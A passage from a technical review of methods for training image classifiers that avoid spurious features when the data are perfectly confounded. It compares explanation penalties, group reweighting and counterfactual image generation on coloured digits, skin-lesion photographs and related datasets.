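The group DRO result may simply be a copying error. In the test of the gradient penalty's settings, the row for λ = 10 has an average of 64.1 ± 0.1 and a worst digit of 28.1 ± 0.1, exactly the same four numbers as the row for group DRO. Two unrelated methods are very unlikely to agree that closely, so one row is probably a copy of the other. It's hard to tell which one is wrong. Among the gradient penalty's results, the average of 64.1 is well above its neighbours (39.2 at λ = 5 and 49.1 at λ = 20), but the worst-digit figure of 28.1 falls between its neighbours, 21.5 and 33.2. Until someone repeats the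 experiment, the result shouldn't count as evidence that group DRO can handle perfectly confounded data.

### Skin lesions with and without patches

The skin-lesion photographs are a milder case, because only one group is empty: malignant lesions with a colourful patch beside them. Rieger and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet, trained only its last layers, and gave benign and malignant images equal total weight. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that the network gives a random malignant lesion a higher cancer score than a random benign one. They also measured the F1 score, which combines the share of malignant lesions that the network finds with the share of its cancer warnings that are right. The results are averages over three runs:

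| Method | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary training, patched images dropped | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP's gain of 0.02 is small but larger than the standard deviations for the AUC, which are all below 0.006. The gradient penalty did much worse than no penalty, but the comparison was unfair to it. It needed so much memory that Rieger and colleagues had to cut the batch to 16 images and lower the learning rate, and they couldn't search widely for good settings.

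The AUC is higher on all images than on those without patches because every patched image in the collection is benign. A network that treats a patch as a sign of a benign lesion is always right on these images, which raises its AUC on the whole test set. The AUC on images without patches is not raised in this way, but it also can't show the errors this rule would cause on melanomas with patches, because the collection has none.

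Heo and colleagues trained a smaller network without pretraining and reported the accuracy in each of the three groups. The last column, which isn't in their paper, is the mean of their accuracies on the two patch-free groups.

| Method | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant | Mean of the two groups without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 | 68 |
| Group DRO | 72.4 | 63.2 | 64.1 | 68 |
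| Gradient penalty | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 | 65 |
| CDEP | 72.1 | 98.9 | 62.2 | 67 |
| Worst-case changes | 65.4 | 99.0 | 71.7 | 69 |
| Interval bounds | 68.4 | 98.5 | 67.7 | 68 |
| Worst-case changes and gradient penalty | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 | 70 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 66.6 | 99.6 | 68.9 | 68 |

The ordinary network does worst on benign lesions without a patch, as expected if it had learned that harmless lesions have patches. All the other methods do better on this group, which raises worst-group accuracy, but they also miss more cancers. The gradient penalty gains 11 points on benign lesions without patches and loses 16 on malignant ones. Averaged over the two patch-free groups, the methods range from 65 to 70 percent, and ordinary training has 68. The standard deviations within a single group reach 11 points. Most of the improvement in the worst group comes from having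 fewer false alarms but more missed cancers. Only the combination of worst-case changes with the gradient penalty clearly does better than this trade-off, and only by about two points.

Bekkemoen and Langseth found the same trade-off with masks on 292 of the photographs. On test images without patches, the network found 79.8 percent of malignant lesions, down from 90.4 percent. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on malignant and benign lesions, rose from 70.2 to 72.1 percent, so accuracy on benign lesions rose from about 50 to 64 percent. On all test images, balanced accuracy fell from 81.5 to 79.9 percent because the corrected network benefited less from the patches.

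A better test is to change the patch and see whether the answer changes. Heo and colleagues replaced the patches on benign test images with the patch's average colour, so that the area looked like plain skin. For the network trained with worst-case changes, accuracy on these images fell from 99.0 to 62.2 percent, close to its 65.4 percent on benign lesions that never had a patch. Much of its success on patched images therefore still depended on the patch, which its training was meant to prevent. With interval bounds, accuracy fell less, from 98.5 to 81.6 percent, and with the gradient penalty added, accuracy after the replacement was 82.5 percent. The standard deviations are between 9.5 and 17 points over three runs, so the ranking is uncertain, but all three networks still used the patches.

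The typology reports no accuracy gain on skin lesions for any of its six methods. Ordinary training reached 88.4 percent, and the others scored between 80.3 and 88.4. Ignoring the patches can't be expected to help if the test photographs, like the training photographs, have patches only on benign lesions. The explanations usually shifted away from the patches, but training on extra copies with altered patches left the share of the input gradient on the patches almost unchanged (32.7 percent against 33.2), and one of the other measures rose slightly.

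### Dropping the patched photographs

The simplest remedy Rieger and colleagues tested was to remove every training image with a patch and train on the rest without a penalty. It did almost as well as CDEP.

This works because one value of the spurious feature, "no patch", occurs with both labels. About 9,700 benign and 2,282 malignant photographs remain, none with a patch. The rule "benign if there is a patch" would not affect the training loss on these photographs, so nothing in training encourages the network to learn it. The method needs at least one value of the spurious feature that occurs with every label.

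The decoy digits have no such column. Every image has a swatch, so dropping all images with a swatch leaves nothing. Keeping only the images with one shade, say 180, leaves only threes, and a classifier trained only on threes can't learn to tell digits apart. The same holds for every dataset in which the spurious feature determines the label. A researcher can erase the swatches, but that means editing the images, and someone has to know that the swatch doesn't matter.

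Dropping the patched images discards about 45 percent of the skin-lesion photographs, including benign lesions the network could have learned from, and means the network never sees a patch in training. Its AUC on all images was 0.93, the same as with ordinary training, so patched benign lesions caused no obvious trouble. How the network would respond to a patch beside a melanoma is unknown, because the collection has no such photograph.

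Group DRO may have done something similar in Heo and colleagues' experiment. Patched benign images are easy to classify, so their loss is low and the algorithm reduces their weight. If the weight gets close to zero, the network trains almost entirely on images without patches. That would fit Group DRO's low accuracy on patched benign lesions. It scored 63.2 percent, varying by about 15 points between runs, while every other method scored above 96.

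Neither approach addresses other spurious features. Rieger and colleagues noticed that doctors often photograph a ruler beside a lesion they believe to be cancerous. In a rough count, rulers or other measures appeared in 13 percent of malignant and 5 percent of benign images, and the networks learned to use them, including the one trained with CDEP. Because both malignant and benign images occur with and without rulers, reweighting could help, but only once someone has noticed the rulers.

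### Other photographs

Heo and colleagues also tested photographs of plant leaves. The network has to tell healthy leaves from infected ones, and it tends to use the background, a nutrient solution in a laboratory dish. Nobody designed this correlation, so it may not be perfect. For testing, they replaced the backgrounds with an average colour. Worst-group accuracy was 54.8 percent with ordinary training, 58.0 with group DRO, 68.2 with the gradient penalty, 78.5 with worst-case changes and 80.1 with interval bounds combined with the gradient penalty.

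This is a real gain on photographs, but the test favors the methods because it removes the background, which the masks had trained the networks to ignore. When Heo and colleagues added strong noise to the background instead, worst-group accuracy was 22.0 percent for ordinary training, 34.8 percent for the gradient penalty and 50.8 percent for the penalty combined with worst-case changes. The methods ranked in the same order, but none was reliable, since random guessing gets 50 percent with two classes.

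On six ImageNet classes with masks marking the irrelevant regions, the gradient penalty alone, which had fully repaired the corner-swatch digits, lowered ordinary accuracy from 96.4 to 88.3 percent. With noise in the irrelevant regions, it reached 82.2 percent, against 87.5 for ordinary training. The combination of the penalty and worst-case changes, which had worked on the half-image decoys, reached 94.6 percent on the original images and 93.8 percent with noise.

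## What do the coloured-digit experiments show?

In the decoy digits, the spurious feature occupies a separate area, either a corner or one half of the image. In coloured digits, it is on the digit itself, which causes problems for every method that depends on marking positions. Several datasets are called Coloured MNIST, but colour determines the label in only some of them.

### Versions of the dataset

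Rieger and colleagues give each of the ten digits its own colour and invert the colours in the test. Darlow, Jastrzębski and Storkey (2020), in *Latent Adversarial Debiasing*, also match colour to digit without exceptions, colouring either the strokes or the background. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) uses only two labels and two colours. Colour matches the label in every training image, and the test reverses the pairing.

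In *Learning Not to Learn* (2018), each digit has a mean colour, and every training image gets a random colour near that mean. The amount of variation determines whether the data are perfectly confounded. *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (2020) uses the same construction and notes that colour and digit correspond perfectly when the variation is zero, while larger variation makes the colours of different digits overlap. With a little variation, colour still identifies the digit, since a slightly orange red is closer to red than to any other digit's colour.

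The best-known version, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), is much milder. It assigns one label to the digits 0 to 4 and another to 5 to 9, then flips a quarter of the labels at random. Each image is red or green, and the colour matches the label in 80 percent of images in one training environment, 90 percent in the other, and 10 percent in the test environment. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025), which penalizes a network's sensitivity to a spurious feature in a learned representation, uses a similar dataset in which the colour matches the label in 90 percent of training images and 10 percent of test images.

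| Version | Labels | Colour matches label in training | Colours in the test | Expected test accuracy using only colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rieger and colleagues | 10 | always | inverted | 0% |
| *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* | 2 | always | reversed | 0% |
| Darlow and colleagues | 10 | always | random, or white on black | about 10% |
| *Learning Not to Learn* | 10 | depends on the variation | random | about 10% |
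| *Invariant Risk Minimization* | 2 | 80% and 90% | match in 10% | 10% |
| *Shortcut Invariance* | 2 | 90% | match in 10% | 10% |

The two milder versions contain thousands of counterexamples, but their training data still favour classifying by colour over classifying by shape. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, colour predicts the label correctly 80 percent of the time in one training environment and 90 percent in the other, an average of 85 percent, while flipped labels limit a model that uses only shape to 75 percent. Ordinary training reached 17.1 percent accuracy in the test environment, and invariant risk minimization reached 66.9 percent. That gain depends on the difference in colour's accuracy between the two training environments, and perfectly confounded digits have no such difference.

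### Why a region mask fails

A region mask can't separate a red seven's colour from its shape, because both are in the same pixels. Marking the red pixels would mark the whole seven, and marking the rest would cover only black background, which has no colour. The case is easier when only the background is coloured, because the model can still use the strokes when the background is masked.

Explanations that highlight image regions have the same limitation. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, trained a simple convolutional network on coloured digits. It reached 100 percent accuracy on the training set and 23 percent on the test set. They show a zero that the network classified as a nine because it had the colour of the training nines. The heat map highlights the zero, which is the correct object, so someone checking it would find nothing to correct.

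Stammer and colleagues describe their test colours as "shuffled or inverted", and how much their network used shape depends on which they were. If the colours were inverted, all of the 23 percent accuracy must have come from something other than the colour rule. If they were random, about 10 percent of the digits would keep their training colour, and the colour rule would get those right. The remaining 13 points would then mean that the network was right on about one in seven of the digits with a misleading colour.

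Stammer and colleagues compare five datasets, including coloured digits, decoy digits and skin lesions, and list only the coloured digits as having a non-visual confounder. They judge that correcting explanations on the colour channels is as difficult and inconvenient as adding counterexamples.

### Four scores on inverted colours

Rieger and colleagues tested three explanation penalties on their version, with 30 training runs for each method:

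| Method | Test accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Expected gradients | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| CDEP | 31.0 | 2.3 |

The 0.2 percent is far worse than guessing, which would score 10 percent. If the test gives digit y the colour that digit 9 − y had in training, no digit keeps its own colour, because 9 is odd. A network that uses only colour then gets every image wrong, and one that uses only shape should get nearly all of them right. A score of 0.2 percent therefore means the network followed colour almost without exception. With random test colours, the same network would score about 10 percent, and its result would look the same as guessing.

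Rieger and colleagues report that the expected gradients penalty reached 10.0 percent accuracy only when it was strong enough to make the network predict the same digit for every image. Such a network is right about one time in ten, whatever the colours are. The result is not a partial success, because the network stopped relying on colour only by ignoring the image.

This result is also evidence about the validation data used to choose the penalty strengths. The researchers tried values from 0.1 to 10,000 and kept the best on that data. On digits with the training colours, a constant prediction would score 10 percent and ordinary training nearly 100, so the constant network could only have been selected if the validation digits had misleading colours too. The 31.0 percent for CDEP therefore probably depends on counterexamples for choosing the penalty strength, though not for training.

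The gradient penalty had no effect, probably for the same reason it was weaker on the half-image decoys. Every stroke pixel repeats the colour, so a network can use colour while depending very little on any one pixel. The penalty can even push a network towards colour. A shape rule that puts its weight on the 10 pixels that best separate a three from an eight incurs ten times the penalty of a colour rule that spreads the same total weight over 100 stroke pixels.

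### Single pixels and groups of pixels

On this dataset, Rieger and colleagues instead use CDEP to penalize the contribution of single pixels and leave groups unpenalized, because a single pixel shows a colour but a shape only appears when several are considered together. Penalizing every pixel of every image would take too long, so for each batch they sample pixels according to how often each position is lit across the training set.

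If two pixels, a and b, are each either lit (1) or dark (0), a network unit that computes max(0, a + b − 1) outputs 1 only when both are lit, so it detects a tiny shape. A unit that computes (a + b)/2 responds to each pixel separately, as a colour detector would. If a score gave single pixels no credit for an effect that needs both, the penalty would apply to the colour unit but not the shape unit.

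Contextual decomposition, the score behind CDEP, doesn't separate the two units this cleanly. It follows one pixel through the network and splits each unit's constant term between that pixel and the rest of the input, in proportion to the size of their contributions (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021, *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*). With both pixels lit, the shape unit's constant of −1 splits equally, so pixel a gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Pixel a also gets 0.5 in the averaging unit, so the penalty on single pixels is the same for both units.

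Larger networks have many layers in which the two kinds of rule can differ, and CDEP clearly had an effect, since its accuracy rose as Rieger and colleagues increased the penalty. But the example may help explain why accuracy stopped at 31 percent. A single pixel also carries a little shape information. A lit pixel in the middle of the image, for example, makes a zero less likely.

Stammer and colleagues call the 31 percent accuracy only a slight improvement, and criticize the penalty as specific to this task and detached from the model's explanations. They are right that it is specific, because a rule about single pixels would be of little use if the spurious feature were a texture, which, like a digit's shape, takes several pixels to show. Their view that the improvement is slight is harder to dispute, because a network that is wrong on 69 percent of the digits still depends heavily on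 colour.

### Brightness and colour difference

A mask can't separate colour from shape by position, but it can separate them after a change of coordinates. A colour image stores three numbers for each pixel, R, G and B, for the amounts of red, green and blue. They can be rewritten as the brightness

b = (R + G + B)/3

and the colour differences R − b, G − b and B − b, which always add up to zero. Pure red (255, 0, 0) has brightness 85 and differences (170, −85, −85). Pure green has the same brightness and differences (−85, 170, −85). A red seven and a green seven with the same strokes are identical in brightness at every pixel and differ only in the colour differences.

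The claim that colour doesn't matter now has an exact form: the output must not depend on the colour differences. Let g_R, g_G and g_B be the derivatives of the output with respect to the three numbers of one pixel. A small change (δR, δG, δB) changes the output by

g_R·δR + g_G·δG + g_B·δB

A change that leaves the brightness alone has δR + δG + δB = 0. The output stays the same for all such changes only if the three derivatives are equal. With ḡ as their average, the matching penalty is

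λ · Σ over pixels of [ (g_R − ḡ)² + (g_G − ḡ)² + (g_B − ḡ)² ]

This is the gradient penalty with a mask that covers two of every pixel's three coordinates. Singh and colleagues give a general method that supports it. They use an invertible transformation T to rewrite an input x as s = T(x), then explain the network as a function of s instead of x. Their examples use frequencies in maps of mass in the universe and topics in news articles, not colours.

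If the three derivatives are equal everywhere, the output depends only on brightness. The simplest way to guarantee this is to convert the images to grey before training. Rieger and colleagues say that reducing the input to one colour channel would easily solve the task, but they chose the task to measure how much a network relies on colour. Conversion also avoids a weakness of the penalty. The penalty applies only at the training images, so the network could still respond to colours that fall between them. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, a greyscale network trained in the ordinary way reached 73.0 percent accuracy in the test environment, close to the ceiling of 75.

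On the advice of the researchers who developed expected gradients, Rieger and colleagues tried a similar-looking penalty on differences between the scores of the three colour channels. This network also never got beyond a constant prediction. The reason may be that an expected-gradients score multiplies each derivative by the difference between the pixel and a reference image. Ignoring colour requires equal derivatives across the channels, which don't generally give equal scores. For a pure red pixel, a black reference and a network that uses only brightness, all three derivatives equal g, but the scores are 255·g for red and 0 for green and blue. The penalty therefore applies to a network it should favour. The scores are equal only if g is zero, in which case the network ignores the pixel. The effect is less extreme in practice because the reference images are other digits instead of plain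 black.

### What grey images still reveal

Converting the digits to grey removes colour but not differences in brightness between the class colours. If a pixel in the original greyscale digit has ink strength s, between 0 and 1, and the class colour has average brightness k, that pixel has brightness s·k in the grey version. If k differs between classes, the strokes of a three may be twice as bright as those of a two, and the network can predict the label from brightness.

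| Stroke colour | R, G, B | Plain average | Common weighted conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 255, 0, 0 | 85 | 76 |
| Green | 0, 255, 0 | 85 | 150 |
| Blue | 0, 0, 255 | 85 | 29 |
| Yellow | 255, 255, 0 | 170 | 226 |

The plain average gives red, green and blue the same brightness, but yellow is still recognizable. The last column uses the weights 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114, which many image programs apply and which keep all four colours distinct. With ten classes, some colour leak is hard to avoid, especially if the colours are chosen to be as far apart as possible, as in *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations*.

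After such a conversion, the images are again decoy digits whose shade matches the label, but the shade now covers all the strokes instead of a swatch. A mask doesn't help, for the same reason as before.

Dividing each image by its brightest value closes the gap. If the strongest ink in a digit has s = 1, the brightest grey value is k, and dividing s·k by k gives back s. As a condition on the network, the output must stay the same when the whole image gets brighter or darker by a common factor. Its derivative along that change has to be zero:

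Σ over pixels i of x_i · ∂f/∂x_i = 0

where x_i is the grey value of pixel i. This works for coloured strokes on a black background. If the background also has a colour, brightness has to be corrected separately for the strokes and the background, and someone has to know that.

Each of these steps encodes what is known about the spurious feature in coordinates that separate it from the core feature. A rule to ignore the colour differences and the overall brightness can do this, but a rule to ignore particular pixels can't. Whoever writes the rule has to find such coordinates, which is easy for colour but much harder for features such as the kind of background or the style of a drawing.

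### Where the separation comes from in other methods

Other methods have scored far higher than 31 percent on coloured digits, using something other than a mask to separate the digit from its colour. Their scores aren't directly comparable because the test colours differ.

*Removing Bias in Multi-modal Classifiers* (2020) manually splits each image into a colour part and a greyscale part and feeds both to the network. Each digit has its own mean colour, so colour predicts the label very well. With ordinary training, the network used almost no information from the greyscale part, even though this gave it the shapes as a separate input, and its accuracy on greyscale validation images was 41.11 percent. Adding a term that rewards the network for using both parts raised this accuracy by almost 55 percent, presumably percentage points, which would put it at about 96 percent.

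*Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* obtains separate features by training one network to predict the label and another to predict the colour. To do this, it creates a set of randomly coloured digits, with both colours equally common for each label. The separation therefore comes from counterexamples that the confounded training set lacks.

*Explanation is All You Need in Distillation* (Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi, 2024) gets the missing information from a second network. A teacher that doesn't rely on the spurious feature, such as a large model trained on varied data, produces a heat map for each training image, and a smaller student learns to produce the same one. The heat maps record how much each pixel counts for or against a label, whereas a mask only marks each pixel as relevant or not. Half of the time they explain the teacher's top label, and the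 other half they explain a different label, so the student also learns to reject labels for the same reasons as the teacher. On coloured digits, the student reached 98.2 percent accuracy when the colours no longer followed the training pattern, compared with 92.1 percent for a student that copied the teacher's inner features. The method can only be as good as the teacher, and a teacher that already reads digits correctly may solve the task without a student. Bassi and colleagues want the smaller network because large models need too much computation for some devices.

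In *Concept Distillation*, Gupta, Saini and Narayanan (2023) use 50 to 150 example images to estimate a direction in a network's inner layers that represents colour, and penalize the network for relying on that direction.

Darlow and colleagues use no information about colour at all. They assume that the spurious feature is the easier one to learn. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it, and then a small classifier on the codes, which should pick up the easy feature. They change each code until this classifier is unsure of the label, rebuild the image and train the final network on the results. The next section looks at generated images more closely. The accuracies, in percent, are:

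| Training digits | Ordinary training, changed colours | Their method, changed colours | Ordinary training, white on black | Their method, white on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured background | 0.00 | 98.82 | 10.64 | 95.35 |
| Coloured strokes | 0.01 | 98.86 | 9.90 | 98.34 |

Darlow and colleagues describe the changed colours as random, but if they were random, a network that used only colour would score about 10 percent. The scores near zero are consistent with a test in which no digit had its training colour. Either way, their method comes close to the accuracy networks reach on plain digits, with no counterexamples in the training data.

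The method assumes that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the core one. If the core feature were easier, the same procedure would erase it and keep the spurious one. The coloured strokes show where this assumption could fail. The edits to those images began to change the digits' shapes as well, most visibly in the nines, and Darlow and colleagues used only 7 editing steps for the strokes, compared with 20 for the backgrounds. They also tested small photographs in which each class had its own kind of damage, such as fog or pixelation, that can partly destroy the image. Their method reached 39.93 percent accuracy on these, compared with 12.16 percent for ordinary training.

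## What do synthesized counterfactual examples add?

A counterfactual example is a copy of a training example with the spurious feature changed but the core feature and label kept, such as a seven repainted in the shade assigned to threes. It can substitute for a real counterexample because it adds an image to an empty group. Making one is hard because perfectly confounded data contain no image that shows what the result should look like.

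### One edited input

In the two-weight model, the training examples impose a single condition, w1 + 2·w2 = 1. Suppose we copy the positive example, which has x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, and flip x2 to −2 while keeping the label +1. The copy has zero loss only if w1 − 2·w2 = 1, the same condition a real counterexample would add. The only weights that satisfy both conditions are w = (1, 0).

In the linear model, the edited copy can give x2 any value a other than 2. Fitting the copy requires w1 + a·w2 = 1, and subtracting this from the original condition leaves (2 − a)·w2 = 0, so w2 must be zero. In a nonlinear network, the copies should use the values of x2 that occur in use.

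Training treats an edited copy like any other example, so a faulty edit can do harm. The table shows the results when training starts from zero and every original has a copy with the same kind of fault. The last column gives the output on a real positive counterexample, where the correct output is 1.

| Edited copy of the positive example, labelled +1 | x1 | x2 | Weights after training | Output on a real counterexample |
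|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious feature flipped | 1 | −2 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Spurious feature flipped, core feature half erased | 0.5 | −2 | (1.33, −0.17) | 1.67 |
| Nothing changed | 1 | 2 | (0.2, 0.4) | −0.6 |
| Core feature flipped instead | −1 | 2 | (0, 0.5) | −1 |
| Both flipped | −1 | −2 | (0, 0) | 0 |

Damaging the core feature a little is tolerable here, although the model learns to use the spurious feature slightly in reverse. Flipping the core feature instead of the spurious one is worse than making no copies, because the model then learns to use only the spurious feature. If both flip, the copy is an ordinary negative example with the wrong label, and the model learns nothing.

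### Editing by hand

Anyone who knows that the swatch in the decoy digits doesn't matter can repaint it. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* builds this into a training loop called CAIPI. In each round, the program picks an example and shows a person the classifier's prediction and an explanation marking the parts of the input behind it. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation marks something irrelevant, the person points that out, and the program makes several copies with that part altered and the same label. This second case should be common on perfectly confounded data, since the classifier gets nearly every label right by using the swatch. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) uses the same procedure and offers the gradient penalty as an alternative for differentiable models.

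CAIPI can alter the irrelevant part in three ways: give it a random value, change it to an alternative value, or copy the value from another training example of the same class. Copying within the class works on ordinary data but does nothing here, because every seven has the same shade. Swapping swatches among sevens gives back the same images, as in the "nothing changed" row above, so the new value has to come from outside the class.

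Suppose a program makes one copy of each of 60,000 decoy digits and gives each copy one of the ten shades, chosen uniformly at random. The copies spread over all 100 combinations of digit and shade, about 600 in each, so no group remains empty. One copy in ten keeps its old shade by chance, so a classifier that uses only the swatch is right on 55 percent of the enlarged training set, or 25 percent if there are five copies of each image. In the decoy-digit experiments, extra copies restored nearly all the lost accuracy on digits and clothing.

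Like a mask, the edit has to cover the whole spurious feature. Copies made from the incomplete feedback in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* keep the upper half of the swatch unchanged, so none of them is a real counterexample.

Editing can also create examples for groups that masks can't. In the skin-lesion photographs, someone could cut a plaster out of a benign photograph and paste it beside a melanoma. That would fill the one empty group, melanomas with plasters, and the label would be certain because the lesion is untouched.

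Recolouring a digit takes one line of code, so coloured digits are a test bed rather than a practical problem. Putting a bird on a new background requires cutting out the bird first. A patient's sex affects the whole chest X-ray, so if it is the spurious feature, nobody can edit it by hand.

### Why an ordinary generator repeats the confound

A network that generates images could make such edits, but if it learns only from the confounded data, it has the same problem as the classifier. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, show this with a variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder that can also generate new images from its codes. If all the zeros in the training data are red, a VAE can't draw green zeros. They trained a VAE on coloured digits and changed one number in the code at a time. Colour and shape changed together, even with longer codes. They report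 the same for an unconstrained generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

A generator trained on such data is underdetermined in the same way as the classifier. Suppose it takes a shape code s and a colour code c, each from 0 to 9. In the training data s always equals c, so the data specify the output for only 10 of the 100 pairs. A generator that ignores c and always paints digit s in its usual colour fits all ten, and so does one that uses c for the shape and s for the colour. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models*, make the general point that several models can generate the same data, so the data alone can't identify the true one.

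Something else has to determine the remaining 90 pairs, whether a structure built into the generator, an assumption about which feature it will pick up, or other images.

### A generator with separate parts

Sauer and Geiger take the first route. Their generator, the counterfactual generative network (CGN), has one part for the digit's shape, one for the colour or texture of its strokes and one for the background. A fixed rule combines them at every pixel:

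image = m · f + (1 − m) · b

Here m is the output of the shape part, f is the stroke colour and b is the background colour. A pixel shows the stroke where m is 1 and the background where m is 0. The rule has no weights to train.

Each part of the network is limited in a way that separates shape from texture. The shape part outputs a single number per pixel, and a loss term pushes that number towards 0 or 1, so it can't represent colour. Each texture part has a layer that cuts its contents into patches and rearranges them at random, which destroys the outline of a digit but preserves colours and repeating patterns. To reproduce a red zero, the network therefore has to represent the zero in the shape part and the red in a texture part.

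During training, all parts of the network receive the same label. After training, each part receives its own random label. For example, with shape label 0, stroke label 4 and background label 7, the network draws a zero in the colour of fours on the background of sevens. Ten classes give 1,000 such combinations, of which the training data contain ten. The classifier then trains on the real and generated images, using the shape label as the correct answer for each generated image.

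Sauer and Geiger tested this on three datasets whose spurious features match the label with different precision:

- **Coloured digits.** This is the construction from *Learning Not to Learn*, with σ = 0.02 for the variation around each class's mean colour. They call σ the variance. If that is literal and colours run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is 0.14, so a few images may look closer to another class's colour.
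- **Double-coloured digits.** The background also has a class colour, which they set in the same way.
- **Wildlife digits.** Each class has its own striped texture on the strokes and its own veiny texture in the background. The patches come from a larger picture of the class's texture with no added noise, so the match is exact.

In the test, colours and textures are random, and guessing gives 10 percent. The test accuracies, in percent, are:

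| Training | Coloured | Double-coloured | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35.9 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| With extra images from an ordinary GAN | 40.7 | 10.8 | 10.4 |
| *Learning Not to Learn* | 81.8 | 69.9 | 11.5 |
| Invariant risk minimization, two environments | 59.8 | 67.7 | 11.3 |
| Invariant risk minimization, five environments | – | 78.9 | 76.8 |
| With counterfactual images from the CGN | 95.1 | 89.0 | 85.7 |

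Ordinary training does better on the coloured digits than on the others, possibly because a single noisy colour doesn't quite predict the label. Adding images from an ordinary GAN hardly helps, as expected if those images repeat the confound.

Invariant risk minimization had an advantage in the comparison with the CGN. It needs environments that differ, so Sauer and Geiger gave it training sets in which the colours or textures match the label in at least 90 percent of cases, as well as one in which they always match. With five equally large environments, about 5 percent of its training images would be counterexamples. The CGN had no counterexamples in its training data and still did better on all three datasets.

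The method received information in a different form, through its designers' knowledge that a digit is a figure on a background, that colour and texture were the likely spurious features, and that shape defines the label. Sauer and Geiger state that they assume the causal structure is known.

An appendix drops the assumption that shape is the core feature. On the double-coloured digits, they use generated images to train one classifier for shape, one for stroke colour and one for background colour, then compare their accuracies, in percent, on data with different strengths of correlation:

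| Share of images in which colour matches the label | Shape | Stroke colour | Background colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.1 | 58.7 | 82.5 |
| 95% | 85.1 | 62.7 | 88.0 |
| 100% | 85.1 | 65.1 | 90.2 |

Only the shape classifier is equally accurate at every strength, which identifies shape as the core feature. But this comparison needs data with counterexamples, because on the last row alone, where the confounding is perfect, the background classifier would be more accurate.

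For ImageNet photographs, the design needs pretrained networks. Its parts start from BigGAN, a large image generator, and a network that finds the main object in a picture. If Sauer and Geiger remove the loss that keeps the texture part free of background, the shape mask grows to cover nearly the whole image, and the texture part goes back to drawing complete pictures.

The test used images from nine broad ImageNet classes, with each background replaced by one from the same class or one chosen at random. An ordinary network's accuracy was 7.3 points lower with random backgrounds than with same-class ones. Adding generated images to the training data reduced this gap to 3.3 points but lowered accuracy on the original photographs from 95.6 to 94.2 percent.

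The composition rule requires a clear object on a clear background. Sauer and Geiger name medical images as a case that doesn't meet this requirement, so the method doesn't transfer directly to a drain that lies across a lung.

### Translating an image into another class

*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Jung, Shim and colleagues, 2023) generates images without specifying which feature is spurious. It uses StarGAN, a network that alters an image until a built-in classifier assigns it to a target class. This classifier learns from the same confounded data. For coloured digits, it comes to recognize a three by its colour, so the easiest way to turn a seven into a "three" is to recolour it. Another loss term rewards the generator for being able to restore the original image, which discourages unnecessary changes.

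The translated image keeps its original label, so the recoloured seven is still a seven. The final classifier trains on originals and translations with the ordinary classification loss and with a contrastive loss, which makes the inner representations of an image and its translation similar. For image i and its translation j, the contrastive loss is

−log [ exp(sim(i, j)/τ) / sum over all other images k in the batch of exp(sim(i, k)/τ) ]

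where sim is the cosine similarity of two representations and τ is 0.01. Suppose a red seven has similarity 0.90 to its green translation and 0.95 to a red two, the only other image. The fraction is then 1/(1 + e⁵), and the loss is about 5. If the similarity to the red two falls to 0.85, the loss is below 0.01. The loss therefore penalizes a network that groups images by colour.

To check what the generator changes, Jung and colleagues trained one classifier to recognise colour and another to recognise digits, both on unconfounded data. The translated images soon had the target class's colour but looked less and less like the target digit. On photographs of faces, where age is the label and gender the spurious feature, the separation between the two features was weaker.

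Their results cover training sets with 0.5 percent counterexamples and the same sets after removing them. The damaged photographs are of the kind that Darlow and colleagues used, with one type of damage per class. Accuracies are in percent:

| Dataset | Counterexamples | Ordinary training | *Learning from Failure* | Translation | Translation with *Learning from Failure* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
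| Coloured digits | 0% | 12.5 | 13.2 | 96.2 | 96.5 |
| Coloured digits | 0.5% | 39.1 | 66.5 | 95.7 | 96.2 |
| Damaged photographs | 0% | 16.1 | 15.9 | 28.4 | 29.2 |
| Damaged photographs | 0.5% | 20.9 | 25.6 | 31.5 | 39.1 |
| Faces, young or old | 0% | 37.9 | 39.7 | 48.8 | 49.6 |
| Faces, young or old | 0.5% | 52.4 | 58.1 | 56.8 | 62.2 |

On the coloured digits, removing the last counterexamples doesn't affect the translation method's performance, while the reweighting method falls to the level of ordinary training. The translation method's result on faces is much weaker than it looks, because there are two labels and guessing gets 50 percent. The test set contains only young men and old women, the two groups missing from training. The method stops the network from following gender but doesn't teach it to recognize age.

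The paper's appendix gives 42.8 percent for faces and 31.2 percent for damaged photographs in the same setting without counterexamples. These figures differ from those in the main table, and the appendix doesn't explain why, so gaps of a few points on these datasets are weak evidence.

An experiment on the damaged photographs tested the contrastive loss and the translated images separately and together. With no counterexamples, accuracy rose from 16.0 percent to 18.3 with the loss alone, 24.3 with the images alone, and 28.4 with both, so most of the gain came from the images.

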